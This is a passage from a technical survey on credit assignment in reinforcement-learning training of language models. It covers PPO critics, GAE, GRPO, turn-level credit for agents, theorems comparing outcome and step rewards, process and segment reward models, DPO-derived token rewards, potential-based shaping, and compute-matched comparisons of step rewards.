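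2. **Keep the critic's predictions within the possible rewards.** An ordinary critic can predict a success probability of 1.5 or −0.3.
3. **Train the critic on the final reward.** With $\lambda$ below 1, the target contains the critic's own earlier predictions. The critic can match it closely and still be wrong about the actual outcomes.
4. **Don't rescale the advantages in each batch.** As the policy approaches perfection, the advantages should shrink toward zero, but dividing by their standard deviation turns the remaining noise into large updates.
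5. **Adjust λ to the length of the answer.**

This recipe, with one answer per prompt, matched or beat a group method with 16 answers per prompt on math, using the same total number of answers. The models had 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. The comparison doesn't count the critic's compute and memory. Wei and colleagues rescaled PPO's advantages in every batch, which Qi and colleagues advise against, so a better-tuned PPO might have stayed ahead for longer in their study.

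During training, developers often exclude answers that hit the length limit. *EasyPPO* (2026) warns that excluding them from the critic's data as well changes the policy's objective, so it filters only the policy's data.

### The turn as the unit for agents

For an agent, GAE can use turns instead of tokens as its time steps. Suppose a run has 40 turns and 20,000 tokens, and $\lambda$ is 0.95. At the first turn, the final reward keeps about 13% of its weight if the steps are turns, and almost none if they are tokens.

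*SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) computes one advantage per turn and gives it to every token the model wrote in that turn. It uses no separate critic network. It calculates the value as the difference between the policy's raw scores for two reserved vocabulary entries that the policy never writes. On ALFWorld and a simulated web shop, SAPO matched PPO's success rate with 24.8% less peak memory and 23.1% less time per training round. It also outperformed GRPO.

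In experiments by Hou and colleagues, a value per token worked better than a value per step. Their version of GAE keeps token values but skips text from the environment, connecting the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. RLEF, however, got its best results from a value per turn, so the better choice may depend on the task.

Long runs are hard for critics whatever the unit. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) sampled alternative actions from the same state and checked whether a PPO critic ranked them correctly. The critic's accuracy fell to near chance for decisions far from the end of the run. Their method, SCALE, adds a separate prediction of eventual success and gives that prediction more weight when it has proved reliable. SCALE improved success rates by up to 4.1 points.

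On ALFWorld, their 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 54.4% of tasks with plain PPO and 72.8% with GRPO. Liang and colleagues found that PPO did better than GRPO on the same benchmark, also with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Evidently, which method does better can depend on how well PPO is implemented.

Turn-level credit doesn't always require a critic. GiGPO compares actions taken from states that recur across runs, and it completed 86.1% of the ALFWorld tasks in Liu and colleagues' tests. This works when an agent keeps returning to the same few rooms, but it is harder to apply to coding, where two runs rarely produce exactly the same files.

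### When groups are hard to form

GRPO must finish several attempts at the same task before it can update the model. Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) show in *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* that one unusually long attempt can delay the update for the whole group, and that larger groups make this worse. They adjust the group size during training to limit these delays.

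Asynchronous systems avoid idle time by updating the policy while other runs are still in progress. Comparing runs in groups suits these systems poorly, because finished runs become outdated while they wait for the rest of their group. SAO, a method from Hou and colleagues, trains on each run as soon as it ends. To make the critic reliable enough, they pretrain it on much more data, update it twice for every policy update, and freeze its attention layers.

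A model trained with SAO solved 29.8% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 27.0% when trained with GRPO using the same clipping method and 23.0% before training. SAO also led that version of GRPO by about 4 points on four math benchmarks. Z.AI used SAO to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. SAO's batches contained 128 runs, and Wei and colleagues also found PPO ahead on agent tasks at that batch size.

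A second attempt at a task is sometimes impractical or impossible. A run may occupy a sandbox for hours or call paid services, and a live user's request comes only once. A critic still works because it carries over what it learned from other tasks. The simplest substitute for a critic is to average recent rewards for the same prompt, but this requires prompts to repeat, and it performed much worse than SAO in Hou and colleagues' tests.

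When an agent's history no longer fits in its context, the system may summarize it and continue from the summary. This splits the run into several training samples. The later samples start from different summaries, so their rewards aren't directly comparable. GRPO can still compare whole runs and give every sample in a run the same credit, but a critic can estimate a separate value for each summary.

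Developers can switch from group comparison to a critic partway through training. *Li²SAO* (2026) starts with a group of runs per task while the critic is still learning. Once the critic has reliably distinguished successful runs from failed ones for several updates in a row, training switches permanently to one run per task.

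## Why a coarse reward can carry fine credit

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, yet models trained with it learn to fix individual steps. Two theorems with different assumptions lead to seemingly conflicting conclusions about how easy this should be. One shows that token rewards can exponentially reduce the number of answers a learner has to try. The other shows that total rewards are nearly as useful as step rewards.

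### Searching a tree of answers

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) considers a learner searching for the best answer to one prompt. The learner starts with no knowledge, submits complete answers one at a time, and sees a reward for each. The rewards come from an ideal policy $\pi^*$, such as a much stronger model. The reward is $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$ for a whole answer and $\log \pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for a token, so the token rewards add up to the answer's reward.

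With $A$ possible tokens and $H$ tokens per answer, a learner that sees only whole-answer rewards may have to try all $A^H$ answers. Zhong and colleagues prove that if the best answer has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$ under the ideal policy, token rewards reduce the number of trials to $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$.

For example, let an answer consist of three choices between "a" and "b", so there are eight answers. The best one, "aaa", has a probability of 0.6:

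| Opening | Probability under the ideal policy | Answers that begin this way |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.2 | 4 |
| ab | 0.1 | 2 |
| aab | 0.1 | 1 |
| aaa | 0.6 | 1 |

If the learner tries "bab", it can tell from the first token's reward that the four answers starting with "b" have a total probability of 0.2. The best answer has a probability of at least 0.5, so the learner can rule out all four at once. Each trial settles one row of the table, so four trials are enough. The formula also gives 4, with $A = 2$ and $\xi = 1$.

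For longer answers, the formula gives too few trials. With ten choices and a best answer above 0.5, there are ten places to leave the best path, so the table would have 11 rows, but the formula still gives 4. The proof's count is missing a factor of up to $H$. The main point still holds, since 11 trials is far fewer than 1,024.

The saving depends on what the token rewards contain. The ideal policy's probability for an opening is the total probability of every answer that begins with it, so the first token's reward already reflects what can follow. Rewards that stayed at zero until the last token would add up to the same total but wouldn't speed up the search. The theorem also assumes the correct token rewards are known. Zhong and colleagues' practical method, RTO, approximates them with a DPO-trained model.

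### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues start from a fixed set of outcome data instead: $n$ runs of $H$ steps from some policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$, each with a total reward $R$. They fit a step-reward function whose sum over each run comes as close as possible to the total:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{runs}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

Any offline method that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

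Now suppose an agent makes the same three choices on the three pages of a form. Each choice contributes separately to the final score, and the state is just the page number. The log contains four forms: "aaa" scored 0.3, "baa" 0.5, "aba" 0.2 and "aab" 0.7. Switching from "a" to "b" therefore adds 0.2 on page 1, subtracts 0.1 on page 2 and adds 0.4 on page 3. The best form is "bab", which would score 0.9 but isn't in the log.

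The totals don't determine the individual rewards. Adding 0.05 to the rewards for both choices on page 1 and subtracting 0.05 from both on page 2 leaves every form's total unchanged, so the new rewards fit the log equally well and the best policy stays the same. DPO leaves the same kind of ambiguity because it represents token rewards only up to shaping.

The amount of data needed depends on how well the log covers the policy $\pi$ under evaluation. Jia and colleagues compare two measures:

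- Trajectory coverage, $C_{\text{traj}}$, is the largest ratio between the probability of a complete run under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{off}}$.
- State-action coverage, $C_{\text{sa}}$, is the largest such ratio for a single action in a single state.

Lower values mean better coverage. If each logged choice was a coin flip, a policy that always fills in "bab" produces that form eight times as often as the log does, so $C_{\text{traj}} = 8$, but it makes each individual choice twice as often, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. With 20 pages, $C_{\text{traj}}$ exceeds a million and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is still 2.

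Write $J(\pi)$ for the policy's expected total reward, without a drift penalty, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for the value that the fitted rewards predict. Jia and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the logged runs are independent, and that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

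Errors in the step rewards can cancel, with one step's reward too high and the next step's too low. If many openings lead to the same state, and the same range of endings follows each of them, the errors must cancel in every combination to go undetected. Every opening must then have nearly the same error, and every ending the opposite one. A new policy that combines these openings and endings in different proportions still gets nearly the correct total.

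### What "nearly as good" can cost

The error bound grows with $H^{3/2}$, so the amount of data that guarantees a given accuracy grows with $H^3$. That guarantee takes 1,000 times as much data for 100 steps as for 10. This is only an upper limit, but longer runs can still need more data.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) constructs a hard case with two actions at each step, worth $(1+\Delta)/2$ and $(1-\Delta)/2$. The learner sees only one random result per run, either 0 or $H$, whose average equals the total worth of the actions chosen. With $H = 20$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, choosing the better action at one step raises the average result by 0.5, while results have a standard deviation of about 10. Reducing the standard error to the size of that difference takes about 1,600 runs. If the learner instead saw a random pass or fail for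 each step, with the chosen action's worth as the probability of passing, about four runs would be enough.

The gap is smaller in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies how many labeled examples are needed to learn to verify a reasoning chain. For a chain of $H$ steps that meets a non-redundancy condition, outcome labels require about $H/\ln H$ times as many examples as step labels, or 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. That difference would matter to a developer paying for the data, although theorists call it polynomial and treat the two kinds of data as equivalent.

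### What it implies for DPO

Jia and colleagues extend their result to preference pairs. For DPO, the shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2}\,V_{\max}\,e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the worst value for any candidate policy. $V_{\max}$ bounds both the total reward and $\beta$ times the log-ratio of an answer. The best policy must be among the candidates, and the labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Most earlier analyses relied on trajectory coverage, which can be exponentially worse.

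Jia and colleagues point out that this improvement doesn't extend to ordinary text. A language model's state contains everything written so far, so the last state and token identify the entire answer, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is essentially the same as $C_{\text{traj}}$. The better bound helps in settings such as robotics, where different histories can lead to the same state. A network may treat differently worded solutions alike, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. So the theorem doesn't reduce a chat model's need for pairs that cover good complete answers.

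The guarantee also depends on the factor $e^{2V_{\max}}$. Raising $V_{\max}$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of pairs the guarantee requires by about 27,000. This comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which readers almost always choose the same answer when the reward gap is large, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap.

### Why the theorems don't conflict

Zhong and colleagues study a learner that has no data but receives token rewards that already summarize the future. In Jia and colleagues' setting, the data cover good behavior, and the missing step rewards are only parts of a known total. If the data for the tree of answers came from coin flips, the coverage coefficient for the best answer would be $2^H$, so Jia and colleagues' bound would also grow exponentially with length.

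If a pretrained model already writes the best answer 10% of the time, coverage of a policy that always writes that answer is at most 10, however long the answer is. The theorem above requires good coverage of every candidate policy, but Jia and colleagues also give a version that is pessimistic about poorly covered behavior and needs coverage only of the best policy.

When the goal is just to pass a final-answer check, the outcome theorem adds little, because the true step rewards are zero until the end and a log of final results already contains all of them. Human step labels and estimated advantages provide other information, and the theorem doesn't imply that they are useless.

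Its guarantee is also limited to offline data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that explores using only total rewards and identifies when this is efficient. It also finds a fundamental separation between outcome feedback and step feedback, so the offline equivalence doesn't carry over to every online problem. The first thing for a developer to measure is how often the starting model succeeds, because in Clay and colleagues' movie-quote experiment, only the model with the higher starting success rate learned from a sparse reward.

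### The right credit on average

Once some answers succeed, a single final score is enough to give each token the right credit on average. Let $g_t = \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the direction that makes the sampled token more likely. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the average of $g_t$ in any state is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid s_t] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s_t) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t) = 0$$

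This is the score-function identity. Let $p$ be the success rate for the prompt and $R$ the result of one answer, 1 or 0. With no drift penalty, the credit that every token receives splits into three parts:

$$R - p = \big[V(s_t) - p\big] + A(s_t,a_t) + \big[R - V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The first bracket is already fixed before the model chooses the token, so multiplying it by $g_t$ gives zero on average. The last bracket is luck after the token, and its average is zero whichever token the model chose. Only the advantage remains:

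$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-p)\,g_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t,a_t)\,g_t\big]$$

In the pens problem, 5% of the answers containing "38" succeed and receive +0.23, while 95% fail and receive −0.77. The average is −0.72, which is the advantage of "38". The correct subtraction after "38" also receives −0.72 on average, but so does any other continuation with the same 5% chance of success. Suppose the model writes the subtraction 90% of the time and an equally good alternative 10% of the time. If each receives a credit of $c$, sampling the subtraction changes the subtraction's raw score in proportion to $0.1c$, and sampling the alternative changes that same score in proportion to $-0.9c$. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1$c$ − 0.1 × 0.9$c$ = 0.

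Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, apply this argument to GRPO. For large groups, the average update for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_{\text{GRPO}}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla J(\pi)$$

The large-group approximation replaces the group's average reward with $p$ and its standard deviation with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Pang and Wang put the error at around $1/\sqrt{G}$ for a group of $G$ answers. With pass/fail rewards, the update's direction is correct on average for any group size, because an answer's tokens affect its credit only through whether it passed. The approximation therefore affects only the update's size.

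The factor in front changes how much each prompt counts. It is 2 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and about 10 for one with a 1% success rate. The proof leaves out three parts of GRPO's original loss (clipping, the drift penalty and the division by answer length), and it requires samples from the current policy.

Pang and Wang's experiments show that rewarding final answers can change how a model reasons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find inputs that would make a short program produce a given output. On problems like those in training, it worked backward through the program in 85% of its responses instead of guessing whole inputs. On the hardest unfamiliar problems, it did so only 48% of the time and averaged 5.3% accuracy over three training runs. The right average credit on the training problems had not ensured that the model would reason the same way on new ones. Adding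 training problems with exactly one solution raised the rate of working backward on the hardest problems to 93% and accuracy to 21.7%, still without any step rewards.

### What finer credit adds

Flat credit has the right average but is very noisy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping* (full title *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026) separates a token's credit into its own contribution and those of all the other tokens, which act as noise. The size of the problem follows from the three-part split above. An answer's advantages add up to $R - p$ and are uncorrelated with each other, so

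$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t,a_t)^2\big] = p(1-p)$$

The flat credit has a variance of $p(1-p)$ at every token. The average token's own contribution therefore accounts for only 1/500 of that variance in a 500-token answer, and 1/10,000 in a 10,000-token answer.

For the harmless opening "3 × 12 =", the flat credit has a standard deviation of 0.42. Averaging over about 1,800 answers reduces this noise to 0.01.

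Token-level credit also allows a wider range of updates from a single batch. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) points out that flat credit can only reweight whole answers. With eight answers of 500 tokens each, it has eight weights to set, while token-level credit has 4,000. If all eight answers fail, flat credit produces no update, but a separate reward for each step still can. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a success. Flat credit's average update is still in the right direction, but nearly all the sampling is wasted.

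*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) offers another explanation for why training works without a critic. It argues that during backpropagation, attention layers carry information about later rewards to earlier positions. Unlike the score-function identity, the paper's proof applies only approximately to real tokens, because it treats text generation as a continuous process. Its bound on the error grows with the policy's uncertainty about the next token.

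### When a fault is too far from the end

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final results it takes to tell whether step $t$ was working correctly or introducing errors. The analysis groups texts by meaning, so "therefore x = 5" and "thus x equals 5" count as the same state. It then assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. At most a share $\eta < 1$ of the statistical difference survives each step, as measured by the χ²-divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the difference just after step $t$ is $\Delta^2$, then keeping the combined rate of false alarms and misses below $\epsilon$ requires at least

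$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

results. Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, the farthest a step can be from the end for $n$ results to reveal a fault:

$$H_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln\!\big(n\Delta^2/(1-\epsilon)^2\big)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With a million results and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, this is about 110 steps at $\eta = 0.9$ and only 32 at $\eta = 0.7$, ignoring the small correction for $\epsilon$. Doubling the number of results adds 6.6 steps at $\eta = 0.9$. Emadi also constructs cases that match the exponential rate, so a better proof couldn't remove that rate.

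The bound is consistent with the score-function identity, which gives the average credit but doesn't limit how many samples are needed to detect it. How much the blurring matters depends on its cause. Suppose a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has a 2.6% chance of switching it to the other state. This gives $\eta = 0.9$, and an error 110 steps before the end changes the chance of success by only 0.3 percentage points. The error is hard to detect because it barely affects the result, so training on outcomes loses little by missing it.

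Now suppose mistakes are permanent and each later step has a 10% chance of ruining the solution. The signal again fades by a factor of 0.9 per step, but a solution that is still correct 110 steps before the end succeeds only about once in 108,000 attempts. The early step is essential, but successful answers are too rare to detect its effect.

Emadi attributes the difference from Jia and colleagues' result to coverage getting exponentially worse with length in deep processes. That is true when mistakes are permanent, because the data then rarely contain a long correct solution. When solutions can recover, coverage of the grouped states can stay good, and both theorems can hold. Emadi's negative result therefore adds an assumption about fading signals and doesn't refute Jia and colleagues' positive one.

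Emadi also suggests that critics with nearly constant predictions may be making the best use of the available information. The critics that Li, Yan and colleagues tested don't fit this explanation, because they missed measurable changes in the success rate. Emadi checked the decay formula on simulated chains, so the value of 0.9 is illustrative and wasn't measured in a language model.

Drawing more samples per problem has diminishing returns because results from the same starting point are correlated. If the correlation is $\rho$, any number of them is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent results. On GSM8K, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and the effective number of independent results leveled off at 2.2. This limits conclusions drawn across many problems. For one fixed partial answer, however, continuations are sampled independently, so their average still approaches its true success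 rate.

A reliable check partway through a solution shortens the distance the signal has to travel. If the signal fades equally at every step, evenly spaced checks are best, and a solution of $H$ steps with a critical horizon of $H_{\text{crit}}$ steps needs at least $\lceil H/H_{\text{crit}} \rceil - 1$ of them. For example, a 300-step solution with a critical horizon of 110 steps needs at least two checks.

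## Producing step and segment rewards, and what they cost

Step and segment rewards can come from people, extra samples, preferences between whole answers, or a model already trained with DPO. These sources require very different amounts of labor and compute, and some produce rewards that encourage a model to pad its solutions if training simply adds them up.

### Human step labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4 base model to write each step of a math solution on its own line, so that solutions could be split into steps at the line breaks. Labelers then marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid paying for labels on obvious mistakes, they favored solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong answer. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the labelers, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6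 times as useful.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" used the step labels to train a reward model that ranked finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The top-ranked solution was correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than a majority vote.

Those two reward models were trained on different data, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on the same solutions. The large step-trained model labeled each solution both step by step and as a whole, and step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Some of the usual gap comes from false positives, though, where a solution reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. Outcome labels worked noticeably better when the large model judged the whole solution than when a program checked only the final answer.

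A policy does not necessarily learn more from such scores. Lightman and colleagues note that earlier work on grade-school math found similar final performance with step and outcome feedback.

### Success rates from sampled continuations

When a program can check the final answer, Monte Carlo scores can replace the labelers. Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024) samples the continuations once to build a training set, then trains a reward model on it that can score new solutions in a single pass. PPO with this reward model raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

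*VinePPO* instead samples during training, drawing nine continuations from every reasoning step of each new answer. It then uses each step's estimated advantage as that step's credit in ordinary clipped PPO updates. According to the summary in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, VinePPO reached PPO's peak accuracy in as little as a third of the running time and outperformed GRPO.

Fresh samples keep the scores accurate as the policy changes, but the amount of text to generate grows quickly. Suppose training cuts an answer at $m$ evenly spaced points and samples $k$ continuations from each point, each about as long as the text it replaces. On average, half the answer remains after a cut, so the continuations take roughly $mk/2$ times as many tokens as the answer. Five cuts with four continuations each add about ten answers' worth of text. A 20-step solution with nine continuations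 from each of its 19 inner boundaries adds about 85.

### Segment rewards from whole-answer preferences

Neither kind of sampling works for a chat reply if no program can score the ending. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) learns segment rewards from ordinary preferences between two replies. The method runs the fine-tuned starting model over each reply and begins a new segment wherever the entropy of the model's next-token prediction exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens. The idea is that the start of a phrase is harder to predict than the rest of it.

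The reward model scores each segment $a_t$, and the score of a reply with $T$ segments is their average:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to give the preferred reply a higher average segment reward than the other reply. PPO then maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, spreading each one evenly over its segment's tokens.

Segment rewards learned by comparing averages can favor longer replies when they are summed. Adding 0.1 to every segment's reward leaves the difference between two averages unchanged, so the preference data can't rule it out, but it adds 0.1 to the sum for every extra segment. Yin and colleagues correct each reward using a mean and standard deviation that depend on where the segment falls in the reply. Their model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 31.05 with this correction, 19.64 with no correction, and 17.34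 with one global mean and standard deviation. The last two versions did worse than a single reward for the whole reply, and both produced longer text than the first.

The table gives the results for Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult user requests.

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, raw | Average characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
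| Before training | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| Whole reply | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 |

The token version scored lower than the whole-reply version on Arena-Hard, so finer rewards aren't always better. The "sentences" here also end at commas and colons, so they aren't especially long. Where the text is split seems to matter more than how many times it is split. On two other starting models, segment rewards again did better than both token and whole-reply rewards.

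Li and colleagues, who start a new segment where a token-level reward jumps, train only on segments whose score has the same sign as the whole reply's score, so a correct quotation in a bad reply doesn't lose probability. This filter raised their win rate by about 10 points over the same training methods without it. They also found that step scores were less accurate than whole-answer scores for tasks such as writing articles. In one of their examples, "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect", the first clause looks like an error until you read the second.

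### Token rewards from a DPO model

A DPO-trained model already contains a score for every token, namely its scaled log-ratio to the reference. RTO (Reinforced Token Optimization), from Zhong and colleagues, turns this into a reward. They first train a model $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ on preference pairs, then return to the original fine-tuned model and run PPO with the token reward

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

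The second term is the usual drift penalty. The last token also receives an ordinary whole-answer score, which keeps answers from becoming extremely long or short. RTO needs no cutting rule or extra samples, but it does require one DPO run and a pass of the DPO model over each new answer.

On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 13.22 to 17.40 with DPO, 19.47 with PPO and 27.00 with RTO. RTO matched PPO with an eighth of the data. SimPO, a loss that like DPO trains directly on preference pairs without reinforcement learning, came close to RTO at 25.46.

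A good part of RTO's gain comes from where the reward is placed. Moving each sentence's token rewards to the end of that sentence lowered the score to 23.77, and moving all of them to the end of the answer lowered it to 21.09, even though the total reward for each answer stayed the same.

### Which quantity to reward

The shaping that DPO can't distinguish from a real token reward is also a safe way to add rewards inside an answer, as Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999. Potential-based shaping, as they called it, takes any function $\Phi$ of the partial answer that is zero for finished answers, and replaces each reward with

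$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The total reward for every answer to a prompt changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the same however wrong the potential $\Phi$ is, and a bad potential can only slow learning.

In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues subtracted an answer's total DPO reward from the reward at its last token, so the answer's total reward came only from the ordinary reward model. This amounts to shaping, with $\Phi$ as the DPO model's scaled log-ratio for the text so far. The score was 27.52, slightly above RTO's. The DPO model was therefore useful for spreading reward over the answer, while its total reward for the answer added little.

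With a perfect critic, even that would make no difference, because shaping changes the correct value of a partial answer from $V$ to $V - \Phi$, and the potentials then cancel out of every advantage. Shaping can help PPO because real critics are inaccurate, and a good potential leaves them less to learn.

Now let $\Phi$ be $V^\mu$, the value of a partial answer if some fixed policy $\mu$ were to finish it. The shaped reward $r(s_t,a_t) + V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)$ is then exactly the advantage $A^\mu(s_t,a_t)$. This is the reason behind the theorem of Jia and colleagues that any policy's advantage function is a valid process reward. If $J_{A^\mu}(\pi)$ is the expected total when the advantages serve as rewards, then

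$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the same policy maximizes both totals. The policy $\mu$ can be an old copy of the model or a weak one. The theorem also covers random environments, such as those an agent acts in.

The guarantee is much weaker when the advantages are estimated. With $H$ steps, a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ and a coverage coefficient $C \ge 1$, the final policy can fall short by up to $2H\epsilon\sqrt{C}$, plus any optimization error. For ten steps and an error of 0.1, this bound is at least 2, while the reward only ranges from 0 to 1.

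Action values can fail even when they are exact. In Jia and colleagues' counterexample, a model first chooses route B or route C and then chooses between two options. After B, the better option earns 1 and the worse earns 0. After C, the better option earns 2/3 and the worse earns 1/2. The policy $\mu$ that supplies the values takes route B and would pick the worse option after either route.

| Route, then the better option | Q-values | Sum of Q | Advantages | Sum of advantages | True reward |
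|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0, then 1 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/2, then 2/3 | 7/6 | 1/2, then 1/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A policy that maximizes the sum of Q-values takes route C and loses a third of the possible reward. The first Q-value on route C includes the expected final result, and the second counts that result again.

Each extra step adds another such payment. Suppose a model restates the pens problem ten times before solving it, and each restatement leaves its chance of success at 0.77. With each line as one action, the totals are:

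| Solution | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 8 = 28" | 1.95 | +0.23 |
| Ten restatements, then the same solution | 9.65 | +0.23 |
| Ten restatements, then "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 8 = 30" | 7.75 | −0.77 |

Summing Q-values gives the padded wrong solution about four times the reward of the short correct one. A reward of 1 for every correct step has the same flaw, because each restatement is correct. Lightman and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so ten extra steps at 99% each lower the product by about 10%.

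Q-values are harmless when they only weight the update for their own step. For the current policy's Q-values, subtracting the value of the preceding state changes the noise in the update but not its average. Q-values cause problems when an algorithm such as PPO treats them as rewards and adds later ones to earlier ones.

### What the extra samples buy

A valid step reward can still be a poor use of compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* compares training methods at equal compute in 1,668 runs on six Qwen and Llama models with up to 4 billion parameters, and tests step rewards on four of them. To compute the Monte Carlo reward, the researchers cut each answer at five fixed token positions and sample four continuations from each cut. They then add the change in success rate over each segment to GRPO's usual credit. The baseline is GRPO with only the final-answer reward.

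The main comparison trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on difficult MATH problems:

| What both methods had the same amount of | Monte Carlo reward minus plain GRPO, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updates | +1.5 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |
| Training time | −7.8 |

The continuations took up 91% of the generated tokens, as the $mk/2$ estimate predicts. Each update with the Monte Carlo reward was somewhat better than one with plain GRPO, but 12.25 million tokens were enough for only 50 of them, compared with 584 for plain GRPO.

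The gap in training time is smaller because the model generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them. The same number of tokens took 0.14 GPU-hours with the Monte Carlo reward and 0.43 with plain GRPO. Even so, plain GRPO scored higher at equal training time in all twelve pairs of runs. At equal tokens, it also scored 8 to 10 points higher on the three Qwen3 models.

Sampling fewer continuations narrowed the gap. These are the results from twelve new random seeds:

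| Continuations per cut | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The extra continuations helped very little. With four per cut, the researchers estimated that randomness in the continuations made up only about 4% of the average squared size of an update. One continuation per cut is probably a better starting point for anyone trying this reward.

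The largest deficits partly reflect a tight length limit. At 380 tokens, 73% of the model's initial answers were cut off, so much of the training went into learning to finish within the limit, which favors the method with more updates. Because of this, another comparison used a 768-token limit and equal training time. The reward with four continuations trailed by 3.3 points, and a version that also trained on its continuations trailed by 5.2. The reward with one continuation trailed by 1.1 points, which was within the noise, and a VinePPO-style version that took four optimizer steps per batch also trailed by 1.1.

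In that setting, the step rewards that took less compute to produce improved results nearly enough to justify that compute, while those that took more fell further short. This doesn't directly contradict VinePPO's result, because the adaptation used fewer cuts and continuations and a different training recipe. Learned critics, which need no continuations, scored within 2 points of plain GRPO at equal tokens but fell slightly behind when the time to fit them was included.

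The study covers math problems with numeric answers and budgets of 8 to 35 million tokens. Results could differ for large models and for long agent tasks, especially if one early action determines the outcome of a run of many turns. The matched comparison also leaves out step signals that take little compute or already exist, such as human labels, a reward model like Math-Shepherd's that a developer trains once and reuses, or the token scores of an existing DPO model.

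One such cheap signal comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Step Potential Advantage Estimation*. After each reasoning step, they insert a prompt for the final answer and let the model write at most ten tokens. They measure how confident the model is (Conf) and how much probability it gives the correct answer (Acc), both between 0 and 1, and combine them into a potential:

$$\Phi = 1.5\,\text{Acc}\cdot\text{Conf} + 0.5\,\text{Acc} - \text{Conf}$$

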